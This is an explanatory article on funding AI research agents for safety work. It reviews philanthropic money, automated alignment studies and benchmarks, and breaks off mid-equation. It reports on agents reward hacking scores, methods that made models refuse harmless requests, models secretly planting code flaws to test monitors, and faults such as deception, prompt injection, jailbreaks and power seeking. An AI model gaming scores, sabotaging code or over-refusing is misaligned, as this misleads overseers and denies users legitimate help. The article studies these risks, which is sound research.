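# Paying for AI research agents instead of hiring AI safety researchers

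## Why funders consider buying agent labour

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, look for ways to detect deception, and develop training methods that make models behave more reliably. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the models. The rest happens in universities, government institutes and non-profits, and the non-profits depend heavily on philanthropy.

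Philanthropic money for AI safety has mostly paid for people, through salaries, fellowships, and the running costs of the organisations that employ them. Some funders and researchers are now considering paying for the computing power to run AI systems that do research themselves. They are interested because donors expect to have far more money within a few years than the field can spend on salaries.

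### What the money buys

A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, reads and writes text in units called tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. Training creates the model, and inference is running the finished model to produce output. Companies that sell access to a model charge for both the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model returns, so a funder's inference bill grows with the amount of text.

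A research agent is a language model with tools and a goal, and it works in a loop. The model receives the goal and a record of everything done so far, then writes the next step, such as a command to start an experiment. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the record, and the cycle repeats. A project can take thousands of these rounds, each of which uses tokens. Experiments often also need specialised chips, which add to the cost. Sources differ on whether to include that cost in the price of an agent-hour (one hour of one agent's running time).

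Agents appeal to funders because a hundred copies can start work the same afternoon, and the funder can stop paying for them at any time. However, copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots more than a group of people would.

Agents can stand in for staff if the two are what economists call substitutes, meaning that one can replace the other, as tea can replace coffee. A funder can then compare their prices and buy the cheaper one. But agents and researchers may instead be complements, like printers and ink, where each makes the other more valuable. Buying agents would then make every good researcher more valuable, and agents would be worth little without a researcher to direct them. The purchase would not get around the shortage of researchers and might make it worse.

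### The stages of a research project

The answer can differ between parts of a project. Suppose a team wants to know whether a small, cheap model can catch a larger one secretly planting flaws in the software it writes. This project has roughly seven stages.

1. Choosing a question. The team decides that cheap monitoring matters, and that nobody has yet answered the question for long programming tasks.
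2. Designing a test. They collect several hundred tasks, instruct the large model to plant a flaw in half of them, and settle how many false alarms they would tolerate.
3. Coding. Someone writes the software that hands out the tasks, collects the answers and passes them to the monitor.
4. Running. The experiment takes hours or days on rented chips, and someone has to restart whatever crashes.
5. Interpreting. The monitor catches 80 percent of the flaws. Perhaps it recognises sabotage, or perhaps it has merely picked up that the sabotaged files are longer.
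6. Checking. The team tries fresh tasks, reads a sample of cases by hand and asks a colleague to repeat the analysis.
7. Writing up. They describe the method and result in enough detail for others to use or attack.

In real projects, a strange result at the fifth stage often sends a team back to the second. An agent that takes over coding and running experiments complements a researcher by leaving them more time for the other stages, while an agent that could handle all seven stages would be close to a substitute.

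### Why money is slow to become staff

Absorptive capacity is the amount a field can spend in a year before an extra dollar achieves too little to be worth giving. A funder can always spend more by offering existing researchers higher salaries, but that mostly moves the same people between employers.

New researchers take years to train. They need technical skill in machine learning and judgement about which questions matter and which results to distrust. People mostly acquire that judgement by working alongside someone who already has it. Suppose an organisation has ten senior researchers, each able to supervise two newcomers, and a newcomer needs three years before supervising anyone else. The organisation can take on twenty people now. A grant ten times larger does not change that number, and the next expansion has to wait until the first group is ready to supervise. The supply of managers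 and founders limits growth in a similar way, because somebody has to start and run each new organisation before it can employ anyone.

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, described the same shortage across philanthropy. In *The third wave of American philanthropy*, Ransohoff (2026) estimated that $50 billion a year would cover the budgets of 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, or 5,000 the size of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. There are too few good organisations to use that much money, by orders of magnitude in her view. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately*, an online essay that takes up her argument, also argues that there is too little to fund.

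The AI safety institutes set up by the United States, Britain and other governments have also struggled to keep their staff, Alexander Berger said in September 2026 (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Berger runs Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders of AI safety.

AI safety has no equivalent of GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people and can absorb almost any sum. In a public conversation with Berger in July 2026, printed in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich recommended GiveDirectly to donors who cannot decide what else to do. He also observed that wealthy people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be effective, want to spend the money in their lifetimes and do not want a huge staff, but can usually have only two of the three.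 He suggested giving through intermediaries such as Coefficient Giving. Agent labour appears to be another solution, at least in theory, because funders can spend more on it without payroll growing to match.

### How much money may arrive

Ransohoff's estimate, from May 2026, combines three pools of money. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds 26 percent of OpenAI, had a stake worth about $220 billion when the company was valued at $850 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Ransohoff valued that pledge at about $90 billion, based on a company valuation of $900 billion and a guess that they own 13 percent of it. She counted another $60 billion from Anthropic's employees, whose donations the company matches. The total is $370 billion, so donors would give $37 billion a year if they spent a tenth of it annually. She also sketched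 a case in which valuations double and donors spend 15 percent a year, which would raise annual giving to around $100 billion.

Berger put the sum at about $40 billion a year when he spoke to Smith in September. That is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends, but under a tenth of American charitable giving. He said he was using Ransohoff's model, so this is not an independent estimate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out that his organisation stands to be among the largest recipients. He had been more guarded in the Asterisk conversation, where he warned that the range of possible outcomes is much wider than a single number suggests.

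The spending rate is the least certain input. Ransohoff defends 10 percent as conservative, because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 percent. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account that gives the donor a tax deduction on paying in and lets them choose the recipients later. Reich countered in Asterisk that after earlier booms the wealthy gave only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year, which would yield roughly $4 billion to $6 billion from $370 billion. The two rates are only loosely comparable, since his seems to cover rich people's whole fortunes, while hers covers money already set aside for charity. But his worry about donor-advised funds still applies, because the law sets no minimum payout for them and the published averages do not show how many accounts sit untouched. Reich also noted that the estimate might be too low, because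 donors who believe that AI will transform the world within ten years have good reason to spend before it does.

Only part of this money is likely to reach AI safety. According to Associated Press (2026), the OpenAI Foundation has appointed one head for life sciences and health and another for "AI resilience", a broad category that covers new challenges from more capable AI. Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, but TNW reported that about half of that is a one-off allocation to global health charities.

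*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) estimates how much of the money would reach the field. Its model starts with the assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders, then accounts for when they can sell, how fast they pay out and which causes they choose. In the base case, funding for strictly defined AI safety rises from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.41 billion in 2027, then jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays near that level until 2035. The 2028 figure is less than a fifth of Ransohoff's $37 billion but 31 times the 2025 figure. In the model, the field can at first use only $0.92 billion of it well.

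PierreChuzeville rightly calls this a scenario and not a forecast, because the split between causes is an assumption about donors who have mostly not decided. But the result matters even if it is only roughly right. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving granted about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems. That is a large grant for this field, and a funder with $6.84 billion to spend each year would have to find about 187 of that size.

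### Dependence on a few share prices

Nearly all of this wealth is shares in two companies, and only one of them, Anthropic, has gone public. It listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion and the founders' pledge at $112 billion. A month earlier, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, had used the last private price. The $112 billion implies that the founders own a little over 9 percent of the company, not the 13 percent Ransohoff used, so the pledge exceeds her estimate only because the valuation rose so much. Anthropic also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund that she did not count.

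Anthropic's share price has varied widely. The shares opened at $111.50 and five days later traded at $82, below the offer price, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) reports that they reached a record $124.17 on 4 December, then fell to $114.44 within minutes. The founders' pledge was worth about $111 billion at the $82 price and about $168 billion at the record, a difference larger than Ransohoff's main estimate of a year's giving.

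The field also cannot count on the money soon. Pollard noted that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is not binding, and Sataua reported that the company's filing describes it as voluntary and revocable. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, added that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. OpenAI is still private. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it expects to be ready to list in 2027, and Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, added that a funding round under discussion could value it above $1.4 trillion. At $1.4 trillion, a 26 percent stake would be worth $364 billion before any dilution from new shares, almost as much as Ransohoff's total for all three pools.

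This dependence is awkward for a field whose job includes scrutinising these companies. TNW observed that if AI shares fall, the budget for independent scrutiny shrinks too. Buying agent labour ties the field more closely to the companies, because a donor who sells Anthropic stock and spends the proceeds on Claude sends the money back to Anthropic.

### From automating safety work to buying it

The idea of handing safety research to AI systems is older than the expected windfall. A member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for it in a 2025 essay, *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*. The essay's reasons are that companies will automate the work of making AI more capable, that safety research is already the smaller effort, and that people will probably need AI help to make systems safe once those systems exceed human ability.

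The author distinguishes two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI systems carry it out at scale, for example by generating thousands of test scenarios from a written description. In research automation, the systems also come up with the ideas. The author expected research automation to arrive gradually, with systems first handling well-defined projects of 30 minutes, then four hours, then a full day or more, and finally projects lasting months, with ideas as good as a top researcher's. The author thought the models of early 2025 were good enough for many pipelines but probably not for research automation.

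The author thought it was a bad plan to simply tell a powerful system to "solve alignment", that is, to work out how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The instruction is too vague, the system might not be trustworthy, and people may be unable to tell a good proposal from a bad one. Researchers would instead move towards steering a fleet of agents, writing well-defined projects for them to carry out and judging the results. This keeps people involved at the beginning and near the end of the seven stages.

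The essay was advice to researchers. By May 2026 the suggestion had reached donors, with philanthropists being urged to buy AI labour directly, and one proposal describes a $100 million grant to do so. Such a donor faces a question the author had asked the field in the 2025 essay, which was what safety method would predictably yield more safety if someone spent $1 billion of computing on it. The author's most concrete candidate was a contest in which one model learns to misbehave unnoticed while another learns to catch it. The author thought a budget of a million dollars or more might buy steady improvement in this contest, because software can count how often the second model is right.

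## Choosing research that can be scored automatically

Research is scorable if an automatic measurement shows how well it worked. Some papers use the term "outcome-gradable" instead. One example is the contest between two models that the Apollo Research author suggested.

With a reliable score, an agent can work without the experienced person who is usually needed to look at each result and decide what to do next. Suppose a team of agents has written 150 versions of a program that spots sabotaged code. Without a score, someone would have to read 150 write-ups and pick the promising ones, but with one, software can run every version on the same files and count the catches. An agent keeps the changes that raised the count, drops the others and tries again, and it can do this all weekend. Researchers call this hill-climbing. Each bad idea takes up a short experiment and none of a researcher's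 time, so an agent with mediocre judgement can still make progress by trying many things.

Automatically scored research only works for AI agents if experiments are short and a higher score means a better method. Agents sometimes raise a score without achieving what it was meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. They can also find a method that works only on the test they were given. The usual safeguard is a held-out test, which the agent never sees while it is working.

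Most of the evidence that agents can do safety research in this way comes from Anthropic, which published three studies between March and August 2026. In the earliest, *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an agent that repairs one fault at a time. It starts from a single example of bad behaviour, writes roughly a thousand similar prompts and as many harmless lookalikes, and retrains the model on them, adjusting the mixture over 30 rounds. They tested it on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. On a published test, the failure rate of a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers, and a rough guide to its size) fell from 68 to 42 percent. The results were weaker on a second model, Llama 3.1, where the agent had to use 85 percent of the training mixture to keep the model from forgetting other skills. People designed A3's procedure, so it is what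 the Apollo author called pipeline automation. In the two later studies, the agents also came up with the methods.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People train models partly by telling them which answers are good. If models come to know much more than people do, some of those judgements will be wrong, and the models may learn the mistakes. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem. A weak model stands in for the people, and researchers look for ways to help a stronger model learn to answer correctly despite the errors in the weak model's judgements.

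In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a team of agents. The teacher model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both freely available and small enough that a training run takes less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The teacher labelled the training examples, with some mistakes, and the student had to learn the task without seeing the correct labels.

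The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − T) / (C − T)

Here T is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and C is the accuracy the same student reaches if it learns from correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as if it had learned from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the student would reach 80 percent with correct labels. If the student reaches 64.6 percent with the teacher's labels, it recovers 4.6 of the 20 points, and the PGR is 0.23. At 79.4 percent, the PGR would be 0.97.

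Those accuracies are invented, but 0.23 and 0.97 are the study's main results. Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best attempt scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing. Each agent had an isolated workspace, but they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which held the correct labels and returned only a PGR.

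Some of the agents' methods were quite simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them, and scored 0.68. Another kept only the half whose labels matched those of similar examples, using the student's internal representations to measure similarity, and scored 0.75.

The agents did much better when each one began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight than others. In a second run without suggestions, all nine agents soon settled on a few approaches. They still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study. More detailed help seems to have hurt. In smaller trials during development, agents did worse when they had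 to follow a fixed workflow. They also did much worse with a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, because many of the ideas sounded sensible but didn't work.

The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' advantage over people. The two authors were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the authors' code to start from. The agents also had roughly seven times as long, since two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours. And the agents could ask the server for a score as often as they liked, so they were choosing methods partly by their test results.

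The methods' results on tasks the agents had not been working on are a better guide. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct, adjusting settings but not changing the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much poorer for code.

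Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The result improved by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. They suspect they used it badly, since they tried only one simple way of reading off the model's own preferences. One trial of a method that was not the best is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models, but it was the only such trial, so the April study contains no example of one succeeding on a large model.

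### Ten faults with public tests

Anthropic called weak-to-strong supervision "unusually well-suited to automation", so results on that problem alone don't show how much other safety work is similarly suited. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI agents on ten problems. Each is a well-known fault in language models that has public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a fixed way of marking the answers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. For each fault, they worked on an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

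A run began with four agents searching the literature and writing a shared survey of earlier methods. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each one read the survey and the scores so far, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing the method before testing it. A monitoring agent checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the research agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model and posted the result where all five agents could read it. The research agent then started on its next idea. Runs lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising, and most produced between 150 and 220 methods.

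The score on each benchmark works much like PGR. It is the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the retrained model has closed. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. With three benchmarks, this is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90, 40 and 10 percent of the gap averages 47 percent, but its geometric mean is 33 percent. If it closes 90, 90 and 0 percent, the geometric mean is 0, so an agent gains nothing by excelling on some benchmarks while making no progress on another. Each method also had to pass a check on the model's general abilities, though the check could miss sizeable losses.

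| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by the agents' best method | Gap closed by the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Under pressure, contradicts what it says in neutral conditions | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% | 15% |
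| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request if the user disguises it | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | No ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No ideas |
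| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No ideas |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

The figures for human ideas include some ideas that failed the check on general abilities, so the humans look slightly better than they did under the study's own rules.

All of these scores come from benchmarks the agents were trying to improve on. Chen and colleagues also held out one benchmark for each fault, and the agents' top method beat the original model on all ten. The researchers then used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents awkward situations, talks to the model under test, and rates its worst behaviour. The retrained models were safer on almost every fault. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

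The methods carried over to new tests because the agents had to do well on several benchmarks at once. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report on a team working on prompt injection with only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark and 2 percent on another. On a third, the retrained model did worse than the original. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each scored on a different benchmark, and again almost none of the improvement carried over. Many of the highest-scoring methods simply taught the model to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. A funder could easily pay for thousands of agent-hours of this kind and get higher scores on one benchmark with little improvement elsewhere.

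Even with good benchmarks, the later hours of a run may add little. Across the ten runs, the best score reached about 80 percent of its final value in the first quarter of the run. For two faults, Chen and colleagues also tested methods from different points in the ranking with Petri, which gives a rating from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On prompt injection, the original model scored 8.7, a mid-ranked method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the original scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. They tested only four methods for each fault, so the pattern might not hold. If it does, a funder would get more from short runs on many problems than from a long run on one.

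The agents mostly improved on known techniques. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. The winning version added a second published technique. It nudged the model's internal activity away from agreeing with the user, then trained the ordinary model to imitate the nudged one.

Chen and colleagues also ran two teams restricted to ideas that another model rated as surprising. These teams matched or beat the ordinary runs on the main score. In the Petri audits, their best method was much safer on power seeking than the best method from the ordinary runs, but worse on sycophancy. Agents can apparently produce more original methods when asked, but originality alone doesn't guarantee that a method will do well on other tests.

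### Did the human researchers get a fair chance?

The human ideas came from 28 researchers, who submitted 30 proposals covering seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea and knew which benchmarks it would have to improve. Chen and colleagues then wrote the code for each proposal and trained the model three times.

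The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. A team of five agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the human idea, or about 32 agent-hours. That average includes two faults on which every human idea scored zero. On the four faults where a human idea scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, the average was 8.6 hours.

The largest problem with this comparison is that the humans never saw how their proposals scored. Under the geometric mean, a proposal that helped on three benchmarks and slightly hurt on a fourth scored zero, and its author had no chance to fix it. An agent that made the same mistake could see the score soon after training and try again. Almost no experienced researcher would expect a first draft of a training method to work without adjustment. Chen and colleagues accept this and say they do not treat the result as a direct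 comparison. A revised version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a more cautious title and describes the human methods as "one-shot".

Choosing the best of about 150 noisy results also inflates the agents' figure. Suppose 150 methods all truly close 50 percent of the gap, and the measurement is typically off by 5 points. The luckiest method will appear to close about 63 percent. Luck on that scale could explain much of the agents' lead on deception, where they scored 82 percent and the best human idea scored 68, but it can't explain their lead on jailbreaks, which was 67 to 10.

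Deception is also the fault for which Chen and colleagues printed the best human idea beside the agents' winner, and the two are very similar. Both train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question, using the model's own honest answers as training material. The agents' version adds refinements, including pairs of examples that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. On this fault, at least, the agents seem to have won by refining an idea that a person also had. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents should find promising methods and people should refine them, but this example suggests the reverse, since agents with a fast, automatic score are good at refinement.

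The agents didn't need a person to supply the first idea either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the human proposals with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets ended with similar scores. The researchers also gave five agents working on jailbreaks five different human ideas, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts.

This is hard to reconcile with the April study, where different starting points helped a great deal. By August, the agents ran on a stronger model and began with a literature survey. They were also working on faults with published remedies, so a human proposal often added little to the survey. Chen and colleagues warn that the experiment does not test whether human ideas help, because both sets of agents had read the same human-written papers. It shows only that the agents could choose among known approaches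 without advice.

People may matter more in other kinds of research. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) examined agents that build benchmarks and found that human direction was still crucial, particularly in choosing ideas. Benchmarks were also the only thing the agents in the August study received ready-made.

The 28 researchers may not be the best people a funder could hire. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at leading AI companies might have stronger incentives and more time and resources. A fairer test would give a few strong researchers the same 48 hours, the same chips and a score after every attempt. They would probably complete far fewer attempts, but might choose each one better. Until someone runs that test, the study supports only the claim that a team of agents that gets a score after every attempt can do better than an experienced researcher's untested proposal.

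### Larger models and an early version of Claude

Small models suit this kind of research because agents can run hundreds of short experiments on them. But AI companies need methods that work on large models, and the disappointing trial on Claude Sonnet 4 had left that in doubt. So Chen and colleagues ran 12 agents for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters, and another 12 on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight chips, so each group of 12 used about 16,000 chip-hours. The agents worked on ten safety problems together, and Petri provided the score.

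The average Petri rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Both searches then stalled. On the larger model, the agents found the winning method 80 hours before the end, and their next 112 attempts did not improve on it. They had found other methods with much higher safety scores, but Chen and colleagues rejected those because the retrained models refused too many harmless requests.

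In the trial closest to commercial use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent was a slightly weaker model because companies may one day want current models to help align more capable successors. It could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. The agent's solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic described as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

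That comparison favours the agent, because it was working to improve the same audit that produced the 65 percent, and that figure is the best of more than 50 attempts. Anthropic's usual training presumably has to shape far more of a model's behaviour than these ten faults, so much of its data would have served other purposes. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a commercial model might well need. The result is still much more encouraging than the one on Claude Sonnet 4, because here an agent's work clearly changed a large, modern model.

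### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic sells access to the models that served as agents in these studies, so it gains if funders believe the results. In the August study, its models also checked the agents' code, conducted the Petri conversations and rated them. But both papers disclose their weaknesses, including the failed production trial and the one-sided human comparison. The code for all three projects is public, so others can check it.

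No outside group appears to have repeated either of the two larger studies. The closest work is an online essay, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which examined runs of the same general kind. It found that separate reruns converged on the same strategies and the same mistakes. A single published run may therefore be fairly typical, but paying for ten reruns does not produce ten independent results. The essay also found that models often misunderstood the spirit of a task when the score was only a proxy for it.

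Other groups have given agents similar jobs outside safety. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours and one chip to turn a raw model into a useful assistant. The best agent scored 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the versions released by the models' developers. Agents beat the developers' versions on some narrow targets, including a test of whether a model can call software functions correctly. These figures are from March, and current agents can probably do better, but the agents' advantage on narrow targets fits Anthropic's results.

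*Automating ML for Science* (2026) tested agents on 20 scientific benchmarks, and they raised the scores on all of them. The average gain was 10.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.4 percent for an OpenAI agent running on GPT-5.4. On a benchmark for finding cone-shaped features in images of Mars, Claude raised the score from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing one standard detection program with another. The paper calls this "auto-engineering, not auto-research" because the gains came largely from familiar steps such as longer training or a larger model. A funder might not mind, since safety research includes plenty of engineering that nobody has had time to do.

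Misreading an experiment matters more in interpretability research, the study of what is going on inside a model, than in hill-climbing. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to use a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features a person can try to understand. The agents could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but they frequently misinterpreted the measurements. In Anthropic's studies, an agent that misread an experiment would at least find out from the next score whether it had made the model better or worse.

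### Building the score

If agents can improve almost any score, the supply of good scores limits what a funder can buy. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can do better on without gaming them. Donors could pay for that design work directly, and a benchmark remains useful to every team that later runs agents on it.

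Setting up automatic scoring takes work. Before accepting a benchmark for the August study, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers by hand. They rejected benchmarks on which the original model scored above 0.9 out of 1, because there was too little left to improve, or below 0.05, because the model might lack the ability to do the task. Each fault also needed a held-out test that differed from the other tests in its data, scenario or format and was stored where the agents had no permission to read it. This work has to be repeated from time to time, because benchmarks become too easy as models improve.

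Some other safety problems already have benchmarks of this kind. Chen and colleagues mention one on detecting sabotage in research code and others on how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, and suggest that agents could work on both. New or very rare faults are harder because nobody has built a test for them. Some serious faults may also appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each attempt took two days to test instead of half an hour, the same five agents would manage five attempts in 48 hours rather than 150.

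## Research that has no reliable score

Much safety research produces arguments, plans and explanations that no program can reliably score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted the field by how people judge the work. People judge "number go up" research by a measurement, as in Anthropic's studies. Empirical research is more like ordinary science, where researchers who disagree about what an experiment means can run another to find out. Conceptual research includes theories about how future systems might deceive their makers, and overall strategies for preventing it. Nobody can test these ideas yet, so people can only think and argue about them. Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of judging empirical science but a weak one with conceptual work, because disagreements in fields such as philosophy tend to persist.

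Even a project full of measurements has parts that nobody can score, such as the choice of problem. A team that spends a year on cheap monitoring never finds out what it would have learned from a year on something else.

Looking for unknown failures also has no reliable score, because an audit that finds 12 faults in a model might have found 12 of 15 or 12 of 500. Researchers can plant faults and count how many an agent finds, and *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists these "auditing games" among the tasks that suit agents. But researchers can only plant faults they have already thought of.

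Someone also has to judge whether a test measures the right thing. A new test with files of equal length would show whether the sabotage monitor had just learned to flag long files, but someone would have to suspect that length was the problem before running it. It is even harder to know whether a safety method will keep working on smarter models, which frmsaul gives as an example of a question that is hard to score.

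### Why more tokens help less

When research has no reliable score, using more tokens produces more write-ups that someone has to judge. A reliable score would let software discard the bad attempts.

Suppose agents pursue 100 ideas, of which two are good. A reviewer recognises both, but also mistakes 5 percent of the bad ideas for good ones. The reviewer therefore approves about seven ideas, five of them bad. If the funder pays for 1,000 ideas instead, the reviewer approves about 69, of which 49 are bad. Spending ten times as much produces more good ideas, but still fewer than a third of the approved ideas are good. If the reviewer wrongly approved only 1 percent of the bad ideas, about two-thirds of the approved ideas would be good, without the agents using any more tokens.

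Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automation is riskiest where flawed human judgement lets errors pass. The danger is greatest if the errors are all in the same direction. Random mistakes across 100 projects would partly cancel out, but if reviewers accept neat explanations too easily, they would repeat that mistake in every project. A company that combined the results could become very confident that an unsafe system was safe.

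Human researchers also get flawed work past reviewers, so it isn't obvious that agents make this worse. One reason they might, according to Carlsmith, is that people usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research, but may lack it for an AI system, which might have learned to produce whatever reviewers like.

Poor feedback could also mean that AI speeds up most capabilities research, which makes models more capable, before most safety research. If an agent finds a way to train a model with fewer chips, it can measure the saving. Companies profit from such savings and will pay people to set up the agents. Alignment theory, which studies what would in principle make an advanced system pursue the right goals, has almost no measurements, and progress depends more on insight than on engineering.

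There are reasons to doubt that order. Some capabilities research needs enormous training runs, and extra labour doesn't replace the chips. Measurement may also become slower as models improve, because testing whether a model can finish a month-long project might take a month. And some safety work benefits from quantity. Thousands of mediocre attempts to hide a flaw in a program are useful for testing a monitor, while that many mediocre ideas for training a model would mostly be a nuisance. So AI could speed up parts of safety research early and leave others, alignment theory in particular, far behind.

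### Can models pick the better proposal?

Researchers often call the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing "taste". If models had good taste, a funder could also pay for models to do some of the reviewing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this ability, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments.

They began with 93 real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals, and the researchers added some of their own. Claude then wrote 135 new proposals answering 45 of the questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience marked the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people marked each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their marks.

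The benchmark uses only fairly clear cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher felt strongly confident about both after the discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs made from 50 proposals.

A model reads both proposals and estimates how likely each is to be better. Its accuracy is the share of pairs on which it favours the researcher's choice, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and the worst scored about 41 percent. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 50 percent, although both were among the strongest models at general agent work.

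Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do by using the marks of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. Those marks favoured the same proposal 77 percent of the time, and 83 percent of the time on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had marked both proposals.

These percentages measure agreement with another person's opinion. Nobody carried out the projects to see which proposal was better. Even if every pair has a right answer, the researcher who set the label will sometimes have missed it, and this lowers everybody's score. A simple model shows by how much. Suppose each researcher picks the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

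a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77

This gives a ≈ 0.87. A model that picks the better proposal with probability m agrees with the labels when

am + (1 − a)(1 − m) = 0.60

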